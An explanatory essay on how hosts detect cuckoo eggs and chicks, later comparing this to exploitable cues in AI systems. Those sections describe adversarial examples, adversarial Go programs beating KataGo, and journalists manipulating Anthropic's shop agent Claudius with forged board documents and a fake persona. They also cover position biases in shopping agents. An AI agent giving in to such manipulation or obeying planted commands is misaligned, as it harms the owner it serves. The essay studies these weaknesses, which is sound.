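A host could reject every egg outside her own category instead of comparing eggs finely. If all her eggs belong to one category, she never rejects any of them. With n equally common categories, a parasite's egg matches hers with probability 1 ÷ n. If parasites lay in a share P of nests, hosts keep a parasite's egg in P ÷ n of all nests, so adding categories reduces false acceptance without causing false rejections. With six categories and a parasitism rate of 20 per cent, hosts keep a parasite's egg in about 3 per cent of nests.

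This is consistent with threshold theory. Standard models treat host and parasite eggs as two overlapping populations, and no rule can separate them if the populations are identical. But a cisticola only has to recognise her own type of egg, which most parasites will not match even if cuckoo-finches as a whole imitate every type perfectly. The same is true of the drongo.

The field study compared only four species, so something else about zitting cisticolas could explain their success. Sharper eyesight or a stricter threshold is unlikely to be the cause, because either should reduce false acceptances and increase false rejections. The close fit between category and response is better evidence, because the three features accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in whether cisticolas rejected an egg, compared with 36 per cent for the features that best predicted rejection in prinias.

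### A forger in the right category

A cisticola that judges eggs by category is nearly defenceless against a foreign egg in the same category as her own. In the experiment, cisticolas kept 35 of 38 such eggs, although the eggs came from other females and may have differed from the hosts' own in finer details. A parasite can exploit this rule with an egg that has the right background colour and the right kind of markings, even if it is not a precise copy.

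The protection also depends on parasites laying without regard to the host's egg type, because a parasite that could inspect clutches and lay only where her egg matched would defeat it entirely. If a share hᵢ of hosts and a share pᵢ of parasites lay eggs of type i, the probability of a match is the sum of hᵢ × pᵢ over all types. With six equally common host types, this is one in six whatever the parasites lay. If instead 40 per cent of hosts laid one type and 12 per cent laid each of the other five, a cuckoo-finch that laid the most common type would match 40 per cent of the time. Parasites of that type would multiply, and the hosts they matched would leave fewer young, which should make the host types more equal again.

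Selection might also erode the categories. An egg halfway between blue and white would match neither blue nor white parasitic eggs, so a female that laid one might raise more young than her neighbours. If many females did the same, intermediate colours would fill the gap between blue and white, and the population would lose the advantage of having categories. Dixit and colleagues suggest that this may have happened in hosts such as the prinia, and do not rule out the same future for the zitting cisticola.

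## Why hosts that reject eggs usually accept chicks

Reed warblers throw out eggs with the wrong markings, yet they feed a cuckoo chick several times their own weight. The chick ought to be easier to recognise than the egg, since the parents see it many times a day for almost three weeks. But when Davies and Michael Brooke gave foreign chicks to hosts of the common cuckoo, the parents accepted them all.

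Hosts that reject eggs usually accept chicks, possibly because learning to recognise their own chicks is dangerous, or because a host that already rejects eggs has little left to gain from recognising chicks too. Neither poor eyesight nor an irresistible begging call explains this behaviour well.

### The danger of learning from the first brood

Arnon Lotem proposed the first explanation in 1993. A host that mistakenly imprints on a cuckoo's egg in its first clutch also learns its own eggs, so it will not reject them later. But a common cuckoo chick soon has the nest to itself, so a host that learned to recognise its chicks from such a brood would learn only the cuckoo and would reject its own young in every later brood.

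An example shows how much this misimprinting could matter. Suppose a bird breeds three times and raises four young from each nest without a cuckoo and none from a nest with one. If cuckoos parasitise 20 per cent of nests, a host that accepts every chick raises an average of 3 × 0.8 × 4 = 9.6 young in its life.

Suppose that a host learns from its first brood and rejects anything different afterwards. Rejecting a cuckoo chick may leave the host time to nest again, although it cannot bring back the eggs the cuckoo threw out. Assume that rejection gives the host one extra young on average.

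| First brood | Share of learners | Young raised in three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Its own chicks | 80% | 4 + 2 × (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1) = 10.8 |
| A cuckoo | 20% | 0 |

Learners therefore average 0.8 × 10.8 = 8.64 young, 10 per cent fewer than hosts that accept every chick.

On these assumptions, learning is the worse choice at any parasitism rate. If cuckoos parasitise a share p of nests, a learner benefits in a later attempt when its first brood was its own and the new one is a cuckoo, which has probability (1 − p) × p. It loses a healthy brood when the first was a cuckoo and the new one is its own, which has probability p × (1 − p). These probabilities are equal, so learning is better only if the host gains more by rejecting a cuckoo chick than it loses by rejecting its own brood, but here it gains one young and loses four.

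This is an equilibrium explanation, and it can also explain why the same bird learns its eggs but not its chicks.

### When the first brood is a safer guide

The argument weakens if the parasite grows up beside the host's young. A host parasitized in its first brood then learns both kinds of chick and keeps accepting the parasite, so it does no worse than a host that accepts every chick. A host whose first brood escapes parasitism learns only its own chicks and can reject parasites later. If a host raises two of its own young beside a parasite and three after removing it, learners in the example gain 0.8 × 2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.32 young over a lifetime and lose nothing through misimprinting.

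Davies notes that parasitic chicks raised alongside host young resemble them more often than those raised alone do, as one would expect if hosts with mixed broods reject odd-looking chicks. For example, young indigobirds and whydahs match the mouth colours and patterns of their finch hosts' young.

Most cowbird hosts nevertheless accept cowbird chicks. Later modelling suggests that learning to recognise their own chicks would benefit them only if parasitism is heavy, clutches are large and few host young survive beside the parasite. Poor survival makes rejection more valuable, but it also raises the risk Lotem identified, that first-time breeders will learn to recognise the parasite as their own. Bell's vireos, for example, lose all their own young when they raise a cowbird, so a first-time breeder may have little but the cowbird to learn from.

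Lotem's argument also assumes that hosts learn to recognise chicks from their first brood. Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, objects that first-year breeders in many species already reject foreign eggs, and that studies have typically found no effect of a female's age on egg recognition. If birds can recognise eggs without having bred before, some might also recognise chicks without having bred, using an innate template that a cuckoo in the first brood could not alter. A bird might also learn from its own nestmates before it leaves the nest. This would rarely mislead hosts of the common cuckoo, since few host nestlings survive alongside a cuckoo.

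American coots, which often lay in each other's nests, have another safe way to learn their chicks. Daizaburo Shizuka and Bruce Lyon found in 2010 that parents use the first chicks to hatch in a brood, which are usually their own, as the standard for judging later ones. By giving parents other coots' chicks first, the researchers could make them discriminate against their own young. Lotem's trap is therefore real for at least one bird that learns its chicks, but coots avoid it in most broods because they learn from the first chicks to hatch.

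### Too few chicks to select for a second defence

Grim favours a different general explanation for why so few hosts reject chicks. A host that removes a cuckoo's egg never meets the chick, so rejecting eggs weakens selection for later defences. He calls this the rarer-enemy effect, extending Dawkins's rare-enemy effect.

Suppose that cuckoos lay in 20 of 100 nests and that the hosts throw out 90 per cent of the cuckoo eggs, saving three of their own each time. Egg rejection then saves 18 × 3 = 54 host eggs. Only two cuckoos hatch, so if rejecting a cuckoo chick is worth one extra young, chick rejection adds 2 young, compared with 20 if the hosts did not reject eggs. As a second defence, chick rejection could easily do more harm than good if it occasionally made parents reject their own chicks.

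If the argument is right, chick rejection should evolve mainly in hosts that accept parasitic eggs, and the known cases fit this reasonably well. Superb fairy-wrens, small Australian songbirds that desert some cuckoo chicks, threw out only 10.6 per cent of badly matched model eggs, according to *Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour*. Gerygones, which throw out cuckoo chicks, also accept real cuckoo eggs. Those eggs are dark and hard to see inside the domed nest, so gerygones may still be able to reject eggs even though they accept these. Grim cites an unpublished report that gerygones remove conspicuous model eggs.

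The rarity of cuckoo chicks is a poorer explanation for why reed warblers in Davies's fens accept them. These warblers kept 81 per cent of real cuckoo eggs in a population where parasitism reached 22 per cent, so, before losses to predators, cuckoo chicks would have hatched in about 18 of every 100 nests. Dunnocks, which do not reject eggs, should be even more likely to evolve chick rejection. Both hosts may accept chicks because rejecting one brings little benefit once their own brood has gone, or they may not yet have evolved a defence.

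Biologists may also have missed some cases of chick rejection. As Grim points out, a host can desert a chick shortly before it would have left the nest, or feed it less without killing it. Many researchers stopped watching too early to notice.

### Reed warblers that stop feeding

The reed warbler provides the clearest example of a late defence. Grim, Kleven and Mikulica (2003), in *Nestling discrimination without recognition*, proposed that parents could reject a cuckoo chick without learning what their own chicks look like. In the Czech population they studied, some pairs stopped feeding a cuckoo chick about two weeks after it hatched and left it to die.

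Reed warbler chicks normally leave the nest after 11 or 12 days, but a cuckoo stays for 17 to 21. The parents might respond to this extra time, to exhaustion from feeding so large a chick, or to the presence of only one chick. Grim (2006), in *Experimental evidence for chick discrimination without recognition in a brood parasite host*, separated these possibilities by swapping reed warbler broods of different ages. Parents that received younger chicks provided care for longer than usual, and those that received older chicks provided less. Some nests held four chicks and others one.

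| Brood | Nests | Deserted |
|---|---|---|
| Four warbler chicks, care prolonged | 13 | 3 |
| One warbler chick, care prolonged | 14 | 3 |
| Warbler chicks, care shortened | 30 | 0 |
| Warbler chicks, normal length of care | 48 | 0 |
| One cuckoo chick | 57 | 9 |

Parents deserted only when care went on too long. Exhaustion does not explain why they deserted three of the 14 single chicks, because a single warbler chick needs less than half as much food as an ordinary brood, even if it stays a few extra days. The chick being alone does not explain it either, because no parents deserted a single chick that left on time. There were only six desertions, so the experiment could not rule out a modest effect of brood size.

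The sudden exchange of chicks probably did not itself cause the desertions. Parents given chicks several days younger than their own fed them for three to six days before deserting them, and no parents deserted after an equally sudden change to older chicks.

A rule that limits the length of care avoids Lotem's trap because parents do not rely on a learned template, which could be wrong. Successful control broods always left the nest within 13 days, so a parent that stopped care soon afterwards would almost never abandon its own healthy young. The cuckoo probably cannot avoid desertion by leaving earlier, because its feet are too weak to grip reed stems until it is 16 or 17 days old.

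Most of the warblers did not desert, however, and those that did had already given the cuckoo about a third of the care it needed. Grim estimates that deserting still saved them about a month of feeding. Whether the rule evolved against cuckoos is uncertain. In pied flycatchers, a hormone linked to parental care falls after a fixed period even if the eggs have not hatched. Reed warblers might have a similar timer for ordinary breeding that also works against cuckoos. Comparing them with populations that have no history of parasitism would help show whether cuckoos have made the limit stricter.

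### Fairy-wrens and calls learned in the egg

Superb fairy-wrens can desert a cuckoo chick within days of its hatching. Naomi Langmore, Sarah Hunt and Rebecca Kilner reported in 2003 that the wrens abandoned about 40 per cent of nests containing a Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick. The wrens abandoned every chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which lays in their nests less often and whose chicks imitate theirs less well.

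The wrens seemed to use two cues, the presence of a single chick and the sound of its begging. A lone chick is suspicious because a bronze-cuckoo throws out its nestmates, but predators or failed eggs can also leave a pair with one chick of its own, so the begging call provides further evidence. The call usually becomes distinctive three or four days after hatching. By then the wrens have lost their brood, and deserting the chick can only save time for another breeding attempt. That time is more valuable in Australia's long breeding season than in Europe's shorter one.

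Fairy-wrens may learn the right call before any chick can mislead them. Diane Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues reported in 2012 that females call repeatedly to their eggs, and that the chicks later include a note from their mother's call when they beg. When the researchers exchanged eggs between nests, the chicks used the foster mother's note, so they must have learned it in the egg rather than inherited it.

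A female that judges chicks by her own call does not need to learn to recognize them from her first brood. Even if that brood holds only a cuckoo, her call stays the same, and her next chicks can learn it. The cuckoo embryo can also hear the call, but it hatches earlier, so it has less time to learn it. The call works something like an egg signature, except that the mother passes it to her young through sound.

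The defence is incomplete, since most fairy-wrens in Langmore's study still reared their cuckoo. Colombelli-Négrel found very little parasitism in her own population. Her colleague Sonia Kleindorfer told Discover that cuckoo numbers seem to rise and fall, possibly as wrens get better at recognising the notes or cuckoos get better at copying them. Fairy-wrens are more willing to reject chicks when they have seen adult cuckoos nearby. Similarly, reed warblers reject more eggs after seeing a cuckoo.

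### Gerygones that throw out live chicks

Desertion leaves the cuckoo in the nest to starve, but two small Australian songbirds get rid of it more quickly. In 2010 Nozomu Sato and colleagues filmed large-billed gerygone parents picking up living little bronze-cuckoo chicks in their bills and removing them from the nest. Keita Tokue and Keisuke Ueda filmed mangrove gerygones doing the same that year.

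Mangrove gerygones removed the cuckoo chick soon after it hatched, before it could destroy the brood, so they could save all their remaining young. Tokue and Ueda saw no mistakes, but Sato and colleagues found that large-billed gerygones sometimes removed their own chicks. Grim cautions that both samples were small. Birds also clear sick and dead chicks from their nests, so researchers need to show that the cuckoos were healthy. Even so, the films disprove the claim that hosts never reject a live parasitic chick, and they show that a very small bird can lift a cuckoo chick.

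Gerygones may wait for the egg to hatch because a cuckoo's egg can protect the host's own eggs from the next cuckoo. Suppose a gerygone has two eggs, and a cuckoo replaces one with its own. If the host removes the foreign egg, a second cuckoo must take the host's last egg. If the host keeps the foreign egg, the second cuckoo has an even chance of taking that one instead. Where clutches are small and several cuckoos may visit, a host can do better by keeping the egg and removing the chick.

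The largest set of observations comes from New Caledonia, in the South Pacific, where Attisano, Sato and colleagues (2018) followed 190 nests of the fan-tailed gerygone over six seasons for *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system*. Shining bronze-cuckoos had laid in 30 of the nests. The parents accepted every cuckoo egg, but they removed all 15 cuckoo chicks that hatched within 24 hours and none of their own chicks. The researchers had hatched four of the 15 in an incubator and placed them in nests.

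Attisano and colleagues infer that fewer than 3 per cent of cuckoos succeed at these sites, but 15 hatchlings are too few to support that estimate. Even if parents accepted 18 per cent of cuckoo chicks, there would be about a one in 20 chance that they would reject all 15. The researchers also saw four young cuckoos that gerygones had accepted elsewhere on the island.

These gerygones cannot be using the odd-one-out rule. They usually lay only two eggs, and the cuckoo removes one, so the nest ends up with one chick of each kind. Parents sometimes threw out the cuckoo before their own chick had hatched, when they had nothing to compare it with. Biologists call this true recognition, meaning that the parents compare a chick with a template. An innate template would avoid Lotem's trap, but no one has established whether the gerygones' template is innate or learned.

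### Chicks that resemble their hosts

If hosts reject chicks that look different from their own, parasites should evolve chicks that resemble the hosts' chicks, just as egg rejection selects for matching eggs. In 2018, Hee-Jin Noh and colleagues found that large-billed gerygones, which are hosts of the little bronze-cuckoo, use true recognition, which favours cuckoo chicks that resemble the gerygones' own.

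Attisano and colleagues tested the resemblance in New Caledonia by photographing newly hatched chicks in visible and ultraviolet light. They then used a model of a peafowl's eye to estimate how the chicks would look to the parents, which have the same general type of colour vision as peafowl.

Fan-tailed gerygone chicks have either pinkish-grey or dark brown skin, and one brood can contain both. The two forms differed more from each other in skin colour than either did from the cuckoo. The edges of the mouth were almost indistinguishable in all three. White down made the chicks look more alike, reducing the average colour difference from about 5.1 just noticeable differences on bare skin to 3.2 across the whole back. Cuckoo chicks in New Caledonia also have down, but those of the Australian form of the same species do not.

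A parent that rejected the most different-looking chick would therefore sometimes throw out its own. The researchers never saw this, even in mixed broods, although only one of those broods contained a cuckoo. The parents may combine several visible features, or use sound or smell, which would help in a dark, enclosed nest. The colour comparison included only three cuckoos and four dark gerygones, so it may also have missed a difference that the birds can see.

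The two chick colours may have begun as a defence. If cuckoos once matched an ancestral dark chick, gerygones with pale chicks would have escaped until pale cuckoos evolved. Egg signatures have an advantage over chick colours as a defence because only the mother determines what her eggs look like, whereas a chick inherits its appearance from both parents. A female that changes mate may therefore produce chicks of a different colour, which may not match the template that fitted her last brood.

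### How chick rejection can split a cuckoo species

Common cuckoos from different host lines can interbreed without spoiling the match in egg colour. But bronze-cuckoo chicks inherit their appearance from both parents, so a chick whose parents come from different host lines may have features of both and match the young of neither host. If hosts reject such chicks, selection would favour cuckoos that mate within their own line.

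Langmore and colleagues (2024) found evidence that this has contributed to the formation of new bronze-cuckoo species. They combined two decades of field observations with DNA from museum specimens. Where bronze-cuckoos use several hosts, the lines that specialise on different hosts have diverged genetically and in the appearance of their chicks, even when they live in the same area. They also compared brood parasites more broadly and found that the lineages that harm their hosts most form new species faster than less harmful parasites and non-parasitic relatives.

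The broader comparison alone cannot show that chick rejection caused the splits, because the most harmful parasites may differ from other birds in other ways. The bronze-cuckoo evidence is stronger because it links a known host response to visible differences between chicks and genetic differences between the cuckoos that produce them.

### Resemblance without rejection

A parasitic chick may resemble host young because this gets it more food, even if no host would reject a chick that looked or sounded different. Common cuckoos in reed warbler nests call like a whole brood because this brings more food. The Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo's call keeps fairy-wrens from deserting the chick, and may also lead them to feed it more. These cuckoos change their calls in thornbill nests, which could also help them get food, whether or not thornbills ever desert a chick that sounds wrong.

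Many parasitic chicks seem to sound at least somewhat like their hosts' chicks. A review cited in *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* found some resemblance in more than half of the parasitic species whose begging calls biologists have described. Direct evidence that hosts reject chicks because of their calls is rare, so resemblance alone does not show that a host does this.

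Young Levaillant's cuckoos, for example, grow up beside the young of babblers, African songbirds that breed in groups, and stay with the group for several weeks after leaving the nest. In the 2026 study, Tomás Redondo and colleagues separated the calls that fledglings make while being fed from those they make between meals. For cuckoos reared by brown babblers, a statistical program trained on the calls of several possible hosts assigned 91 per cent of the between-meal calls to brown babblers, but most of the feeding calls to a different babbler species. The program treated each call as separate evidence, although many came from the same bird, so the match is less certain than the number of calls suggests.

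If the resemblance evolved mainly to get more food, one might expect the feeding calls to match best. Calls made between meals could attract an adult with food, but they might also help the cuckoo stay with the group. Babblers use similar calls to stay together, and they sometimes attack the young cuckoos they are feeding. Redondo and colleagues reported two such attacks in The Gambia, adding to earlier reports from other babblers. No one has shown that babblers attack young cuckoos or reject nestlings because they sound wrong.

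Playback experiments could test these possibilities by playing, alongside a young cuckoo, either its usual between-meal call or one that does not match the babblers'. If the mismatched call only reduced feeding, the resemblance would help the cuckoo get food. If it made babblers drive the cuckoo away, they would be selecting against poor mimics even though they had accepted the egg and raised the chick.

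## When people and programs search for an AI system's exploitable cues

A bird's response rules come from natural selection and learning. An AI system gets most of its rules from training, in which a program adjusts the system's internal weights until it performs well on many examples. The system can come to rely on a cue that usually accompanied the right answer in those examples. Someone can then exploit the system by presenting the cue without the thing it normally indicates.

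An outsider can also mislead an AI system without exploiting such a cue. A customer might falsely tell a shopkeeping program that the owner has promised a discount. If the program grants it, the mistake comes from false information, since the discount would have been right if the claim were true. A seller might instead hide a command in a product description. If a shopping program obeys it, the program has followed text that it should have treated only as information. Exploiting a learned preference requires neither a falsehood nor a command. For instance, a product's place on a page can change what a program buys, even though it is not a claim about the product's quality.

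### Image classifiers and features people do not notice

Researchers have known for more than a decade that a change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, fool classifiers because classifiers respond to real patterns that are invisible to people and easy to change. Many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as flukes of limited data or oddities of large networks.

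Suppose a classifier has to tell dogs from cats. Let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let f(x) measure how strongly picture x shows some feature. The feature is useful if y × f(x) is above zero on average, because it then tends to indicate the right answer. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after someone changes each picture in the most harmful way a fixed limit allows.

For example, the average might be 0.5 for ear shape and 0.05 for a faint texture, and the permitted changes might shift either by 0.1. Ear shape would still indicate the right answer, with an average of 0.4, but the texture would indicate the wrong one, with an average of −0.05. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the classifier learns to use both features.

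Ilyas and colleagues tested how much classifiers rely on fragile features using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They picked a new label at random for each photograph, altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier gave that label, and relabelled it to match. A person might see an obvious dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent for a classifier trained normally and 10 per cent for guessing.

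The alterations might have added a little visible evidence for the new labels. In a second version, the researchers therefore gave each kind of object its own fixed wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, were labelled as cats. A classifier that learned from visible features would then call dogs cats in the test. The new classifier still identified 43.7 per cent of the test images correctly, so it must have learned a good deal from features that people do not see.

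These fragile features differ from the hidden preferences in Enquist and Arak's small networks, which appeared only with patterns outside the training set. Fragile features help a classifier with ordinary pictures, so ordinary training strengthens them. They also help explain why an alteration designed to fool one classifier often fools another, because networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn similar features.

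Other researchers have questioned how far this explanation goes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test, in which fragile features count as useful only if a network can learn good general descriptions of images from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that some attacks do not use predictive features. Their experiment shows that classifiers learn exploitable cues because the cues help them classify images, but it does not show that every successful attack depends on such a cue.

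### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

The clearest case of one program exploiting another is in Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It was trained simply to win, and it plays far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat the Go AI KataGo. Each program played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. It could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position but could not see the network's weights.

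The first opponent won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, which means without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules favoured the opponent. Training the opponent took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing at such moments, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

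The researchers trained another opponent against the corrected KataGo, and this opponent found a more serious weakness. It drew KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo judges whether a group is safe from the group's appearance, and it badly misjudged these rings. It often estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until one move before the capture.

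The opponent won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Looking further ahead therefore helped, but examining that many positions would take too long in most games.

The program that beat the Go AI KataGo was a poor player, and human amateurs could beat it. It had learned to make KataGo blunder, using 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. Humans can carry out the attack too. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it by studying the program's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

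Two other strong Go programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the opponent beat Leela Zero in 6.1 per cent of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5 per cent. These rates are low, but an opponent that loses to amateurs should almost never beat either program.

### Repairing KataGo and attacking it again

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting some of its practice games, initially 0.08 per cent, from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original opponent lost all 50 of its games against a new version that examined just 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the repaired versions. It won 47 per cent of 400 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

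Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough defences. They attacked KataGo versions that had practised for longer on ring positions. They also ran nine rounds of a simulated arms race, in which KataGo trained against the latest opponent and the opponent then trained against the new KataGo. They then replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, to test whether the usual design caused the weakness by judging groups from small patches of the board.

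New opponents beat all three, although their success depended on how far KataGo searched.

| Defence | New opponent | Positions KataGo examined per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
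| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from recapturing. The opponent using this attack needed about 6 per cent as much computing as the version of KataGo it beat. It did not use a ring, so it exploited a different weakness from the one that had been repaired.

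In the simulated arms race, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the opponent it had just trained against, provided it searched a little. But it learned to handle only the particular rings it had seen, not rings in general. A small change in the size of the ring, or in the stones inside it, could defeat it again. Human players find all these variations about equally easy to handle.

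The vision transformer's failure suggests that the usual network design is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, though they did not test this directly. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds such positions.

The defences gave some protection. The separately trained opponent won 81 per cent of games when the defended KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65 per cent to 27 per cent when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. A defender could therefore resist any known attack with relatively little computing, and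 Tseng and colleagues think that training against a much larger collection of attacks might protect against new ones too.

All these tests favour the attacker in one respect, because KataGo stays the same while its opponent practises against it. A version that learned during the contest might do better. But Go should be easy to defend, since an attacker can only make legal moves and the goal is always clear.

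*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar pattern in a decoder, a program that corrects errors in quantum computers. A learning program searched for errors that the decoder would handle wrongly, and succeeded 36,610 times at one weak spot. After the developers retrained the decoder, successes at that spot fell by 96 per cent to 1,339, while the decoder's accuracy on ordinary errors slipped from about 96 to 94.5 per cent. A new attacking program then found another weak spot, which accounted for most of its successes, so the fall at the first spot is a poor measure of how much safer the decoder had become.

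### Customers who bargained with a shopkeeper

Customers with no technical access can search for a system's weaknesses by talking to it. In *Project Vend* (2025), a version of the AI company Anthropic's language model Claude, which staff nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Its job was to make a profit by choosing stock, setting prices and answering customers, mostly Anthropic employees, over a workplace chat service. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, handled the physical work.

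The first version used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Customers talked it into issuing many discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted and giving some items away, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25 per cent staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic suggested that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. On this account, a customer's request is the exploitable cue. Granting requests usually serves the person a model is assisting, but a shopkeeper works for the owner, whose interests conflict with those of a customer asking for a discount.

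Claudius also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, a mistake that doesn't require a wish to please anyone.

For the second phase, Anthropic used the newer Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. It let Claudius see what it had paid for each item and required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It also added a second AI agent as chief executive, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Most of the business's loss-making weeks disappeared. After Anthropic added the chief executive, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half.

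However, the chief executive was a weak safeguard. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both also lost the shop revenue. Anthropic noted that the two agents shared many blind spots because they used the same underlying model. Anthropic gave more credit to the new procedures than to the chief executive.

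These figures do not prove that a learned tendency to please caused the losses. Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions during the same period, and customers also grew tired of asking for deals. A better test would give the same requests to models with different amounts of helpfulness training and count how often each gave in.

### False claims in the newsroom

In late 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try to outwit Claudius. Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, describes nearly 70 of them bargaining with it through the newspaper's chat service. One journalist sent more than 140 messages and persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, after which Claudius announced a free-for-all. It also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and gave it away. Claudius soon lost more than $1,000.

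Some of these successes depended on false information. One journalist told Claudius that it had broken a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. After Anthropic installed the newer model and the chief executive, another journalist produced forged company documents in which the board suspended the chief executive's authority and all profit-making sales. Both agents eventually accepted the documents, and everything became free again.

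Obeying the board's decision would have been reasonable if the decision had been real. Claudius's error was to accept an interested party's claim without checking it. The made-up rule is a less clear case of misinformation, because even a real rule about disclosing identities would not obviously require a shop to give its goods away. A habit of agreeing with customers may have made Claudius less careful, but a shopkeeper that cared only about profit could also be fooled by a convincing forgery. The long campaign about the Soviet machine is a better example of learned agreeableness, since nobody could reasonably mistake it for useful information about the business.

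Another possible explanation, offered by Anthropic and Andon Labs, is that the conversation had become too long for the model to keep track of its goals. The model also had fewer safeguards than the versions Anthropic's customers use. The newsroom test shows what determined people could get from this system, but not how often they succeeded, because failed attempts were not counted.

### What makes a shopping program choose a product

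Experiments on programs that buy things give better measurements because researchers can change one cue at a time. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and asked three language models to choose a good product for a typical person. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product types, the researchers created 500 scenarios, shuffling the positions and randomly varying the prices, ratings, review counts and promotional badges.

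They then estimated a score U for every product, made up of separate contributions from its position, price and other features. The chance that a model chooses product j is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) ÷ [exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈)]

For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, and being in the second column instead of the fourth added 0.557. Together these multiply the product's weight in the formula by exp(1.781), or about 5.9. If all eight products were otherwise identical, Claude would choose the one at the bottom right 4.5 per cent of the time and the one in the second column of the top row about 27 per cent of the time. A buyer that ignored position would choose each 12.5 per cent of the time.

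The other models also favoured the top row but preferred different columns. The position figures in the table follow from the published estimates.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best position for one of eight identical products | Top row, second column: 27% | Top row, first column: 37% | Top row, third column: 20% |
| Worst position | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Product normally chosen 10% of the time, with an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
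| The same product with a "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

In a real shop, a product near the top may be there because it is popular or suits the search, so position can be a sensible proxy for quality. Here, position was random. The effect persisted both when the models were told to ignore position and when they received a plain list instead of a picture of the page. It is therefore a strong example of a learned preference that a seller or shop owner could exploit without lying.

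The "Overall Pick" badge is a less clear example. Shoppers normally have some reason to trust a shop's recommendation, but the researchers assigned the badge at random, so the models were responding partly to false information. Telling the models to focus on price reduced the badge's effect.

The "Sponsored" badge counted slightly against a product in the models' choices, but an advertiser could still gain if the payment also bought a better position. With Claude Sonnet 4, the badge multiplied a product's weight by about 0.87 and a move to the top row multiplied it by 3.4, so the two together roughly tripled it.

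The order in which offers arrive can matter as much as their place on a page. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which some AI agents were meant to find customers the best deal, while others represented restaurants and building contractors. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

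Accepting the first adequate offer can be sensible when looking further takes time and effort. But Bansal and colleagues expected markets of this kind to benefit customers because agents can compare many offers quickly and easily. A business that discovered the bias toward first offers could win more orders by answering faster, without improving what it sold.

### Sellers that use AI to write for AI

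Sellers can also use one AI system to work out what another prefers. Allouah and colleagues had each buying model choose 200 times from the same eight products, shuffled each time. They picked one product and gave another language model a picture of the page, the product's features and every competitor's share of sales. This selling agent rewrote the product's description to appeal to the buyer. The researchers told it not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. They then repeated the 200 choices with the new description and the same shuffles.

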